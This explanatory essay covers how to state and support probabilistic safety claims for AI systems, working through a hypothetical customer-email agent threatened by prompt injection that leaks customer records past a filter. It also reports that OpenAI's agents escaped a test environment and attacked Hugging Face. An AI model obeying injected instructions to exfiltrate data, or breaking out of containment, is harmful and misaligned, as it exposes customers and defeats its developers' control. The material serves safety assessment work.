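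| Failure rate of faulty software | Faulty programs left after 1,000 test flights | Failures in the next 1,000 flights | Chance that a program still in use fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 flights | Almost none | Almost none | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,400 flights | 49 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1 million flights | Nearly 100 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

In the middle row, 949 programs remain in use, and 25 of them fail. This is close to the worst possible rate, because software that fails more often seldom passes the tests, and more reliable software seldom fails soon afterwards. So even without knowing the failure rate, the assessor can say the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 flights is at most about 2.6%.

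The limit rises if the claim covers more flights:

| Flights covered by the claim, after 1,000 without a failure | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |
| 100 million | Just under 10% |

After another 1,000 flights without a failure, the airline has made 2,000 and can make 2,000 more with the same 2.6% limit on the risk of failure. If it doubles the number of flights at every stage, it passes 100 million after 17 stages. The combined risk of those stages can't exceed the 10% chance that the software was faulty from the start, because that possible fault is the source of the risk at every stage. Adding the 17 limits together would therefore overstate the risk, at 44%. But the combined risk can come close to 10%, so it would be wrong to describe the 2.6% as the risk over the aircraft's life.

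The calculation relies heavily on the initial 90%. If the assessor was too optimistic, the first passengers face a higher risk than calculated. It also assumes that software can be free of faults, which is unrealistic for a language model that generates its answers partly at random. If a good AI system instead fails once in a million uses, a stage of 1,000 uses adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, but a stage of a million uses has a 63% chance of a failure, however well the earlier stages went. The developer would have to stop expanding long before that or find evidence of a lower failure rate.

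Evidence from operation is also weaker if the uses resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. If the assessor is 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults, further tests without a failure never reduce confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor rules out the system being free of faults, a long enough run of successes can reduce that confidence, because it may suggest that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions. Similarly, an AI service can answer millions of similar questions without receiving the unusual one that causes harm.

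### One claim in two forms

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to read and answer customers' emails. The main danger is prompt injection through those emails. The company estimates that at most one email in 1,000 is an attack, and a separate filter checks everything the agent sends.

| Part of the claim | As a rate | As a lifetime probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack makes the agent send an outsider the records of over 10,000 customers | The same |
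| Exposure window | One incoming email | 12 months or 1 million incoming emails, whichever ends first |
| Probability | At most 1 in 100 million | At most 1% |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Operating conditions | Same model, tools and filter as in the tests; at most one email in 1,000 is an attack | The same |
| Events that void the claim | A change to the model, tools or filter; more attacks than assumed; a leak; two attacks that get past the model, even if the filter stops them | The same |

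If a leak happens on average once in 100 million emails, it is a 100-year event for a service that handles a million emails a year, but at 100 million a year the company should expect one every year. Stating the threshold as a lifetime probability with a limit on the number of emails prevents the risk from growing unnoticed as the service becomes popular.

To connect the claim with an evaluation, the company multiplies the number of emails by the share that are attacks, the model's failure rate per attack, and the share of leaks that the filter misses. If the filter misses at most one leak in ten, the model can fail on at most one attack in 10,000:

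1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.01

By the rule of three, about 30,000 test attacks without a success would support this failure rate at 95% confidence. The other two estimates can also be wrong, so if the company has 95% confidence in each of the three, its confidence that all hold could be as low as 85%. To reach 95% for the whole claim, it can divide the 5% of doubt equally among the three estimates. Each then needs about 98.3% confidence, which raises the required number of test attacks to about 41,000.

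The filter is probably the weakest step. The calculation assumes that it catches nine leaks in ten even when an attacker has already fooled the model. An attacker who tells the agent to disguise the data may defeat both the model and the filter, so the company should test the filter on attacks that got past a model. If the filter missed every such leak, the chance of harm would be 10% instead of 1%.

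The claim's last condition lets the company notice a mistake before any data is leaked. With 1,000 attacks in the year and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of attacks that get past the model is 0.1. The chance of at least one is 9.5%, so a single success might be bad luck but should still lead to a review. The chance of two or more is only 0.5%, so two or more would be strong evidence that the true failure rate is higher than claimed.

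### Expiry and renewal

When the 12 months end, the company has to make a new claim. Suppose it expects 10 million emails in the second year. It can repeat the claim of 1 in 100 million per email with the same evidence, but the chance of a leak over the year rises to almost 10%. To keep that chance at 1%, it has to show a failure rate ten times lower, which takes about 410,000 test attacks without a success. A year of safe operation adds only about 1,000 attacks to that total, though real attacks may be more informative than the company's own.

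Some events should end a safety claim before its expiry date. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for safety cases in which the top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer compares the new version with the old one and checks that the new version's safety measurements stay within limits declared in advance. Their templates also require a list of the changes that require a new assessment. At most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

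OpenAI already uses both dates and events to decide when to review its reports under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. This is weaker than expiry, because a model can stay in use while the company revises its report, whereas a developer whose claim has expired needs a new one to continue.

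Some evidence from before a change remains useful afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting can support a claim about another. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car is safe enough and 90% confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of cases there instead of 14%. After 200 trips through test scenarios in the new setting without a failure, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to only about 90%, and more evidence from the old setting hardly helps, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the settings are comparable. Similarly, when an AI developer replaces a model, a million safe conversations with the old model are useful only as far as the developer can show that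 the new one is at least as safe.

### The objection to numbers

For a new AI system, many of these numbers, such as the share of emails that are attacks, would be guesses. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. They note that the vast majority of AI safety cases so far rely on qualitative reasoning, which safety engineers also accept.

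A deterministic argument can avoid probabilities. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that can't send sensitive data out because it has no access to an outside network. British safety law offers a more flexible alternative by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it can make that comparison one safeguard at a time. Engineers can inspect a network connection or compare two safeguards more easily than they can defend a figure of 1 in 100 million.

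A deterministic argument is only as reliable as its premises. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since concluded that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. If a model might get around the barrier, someone has to judge how likely that is. Mathematical proofs are not an easy alternative, since Feakins and colleagues doubt that such proofs can work for large general-purpose neural networks.

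Qualitative verdicts, like capability thresholds, rest on an unstated judgement about probability. Two reviewers can agree that a system is "acceptably safe" when one means a 1 in 100 chance of harm and the other means 1 in a million. Developers can also combine numerical and deterministic rules, as aviation regulators do when they limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight-hour and also require that no single failure be catastrophic.

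When the evidence for a number is weak, the developer can shorten the exposure window. If the email company limits its claim to a trial of 10,000 emails, it can support a 1% limit on the chance of a leak with about 410 test attacks instead of 41,000. This helps much less with catastrophes, for which 1% is far too high even in a short trial. A limit of one in a million over the same 10,000 emails would require about 4 million test attacks, none of them successful.

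A developer that can't defend even a rough range for the probability of harm should leave it out and rely on barriers, capability limits and expert judgement. It can still specify the harm, the operating conditions, the date approval ends and the events that would end it sooner, because none of these requires an estimate of the risk.
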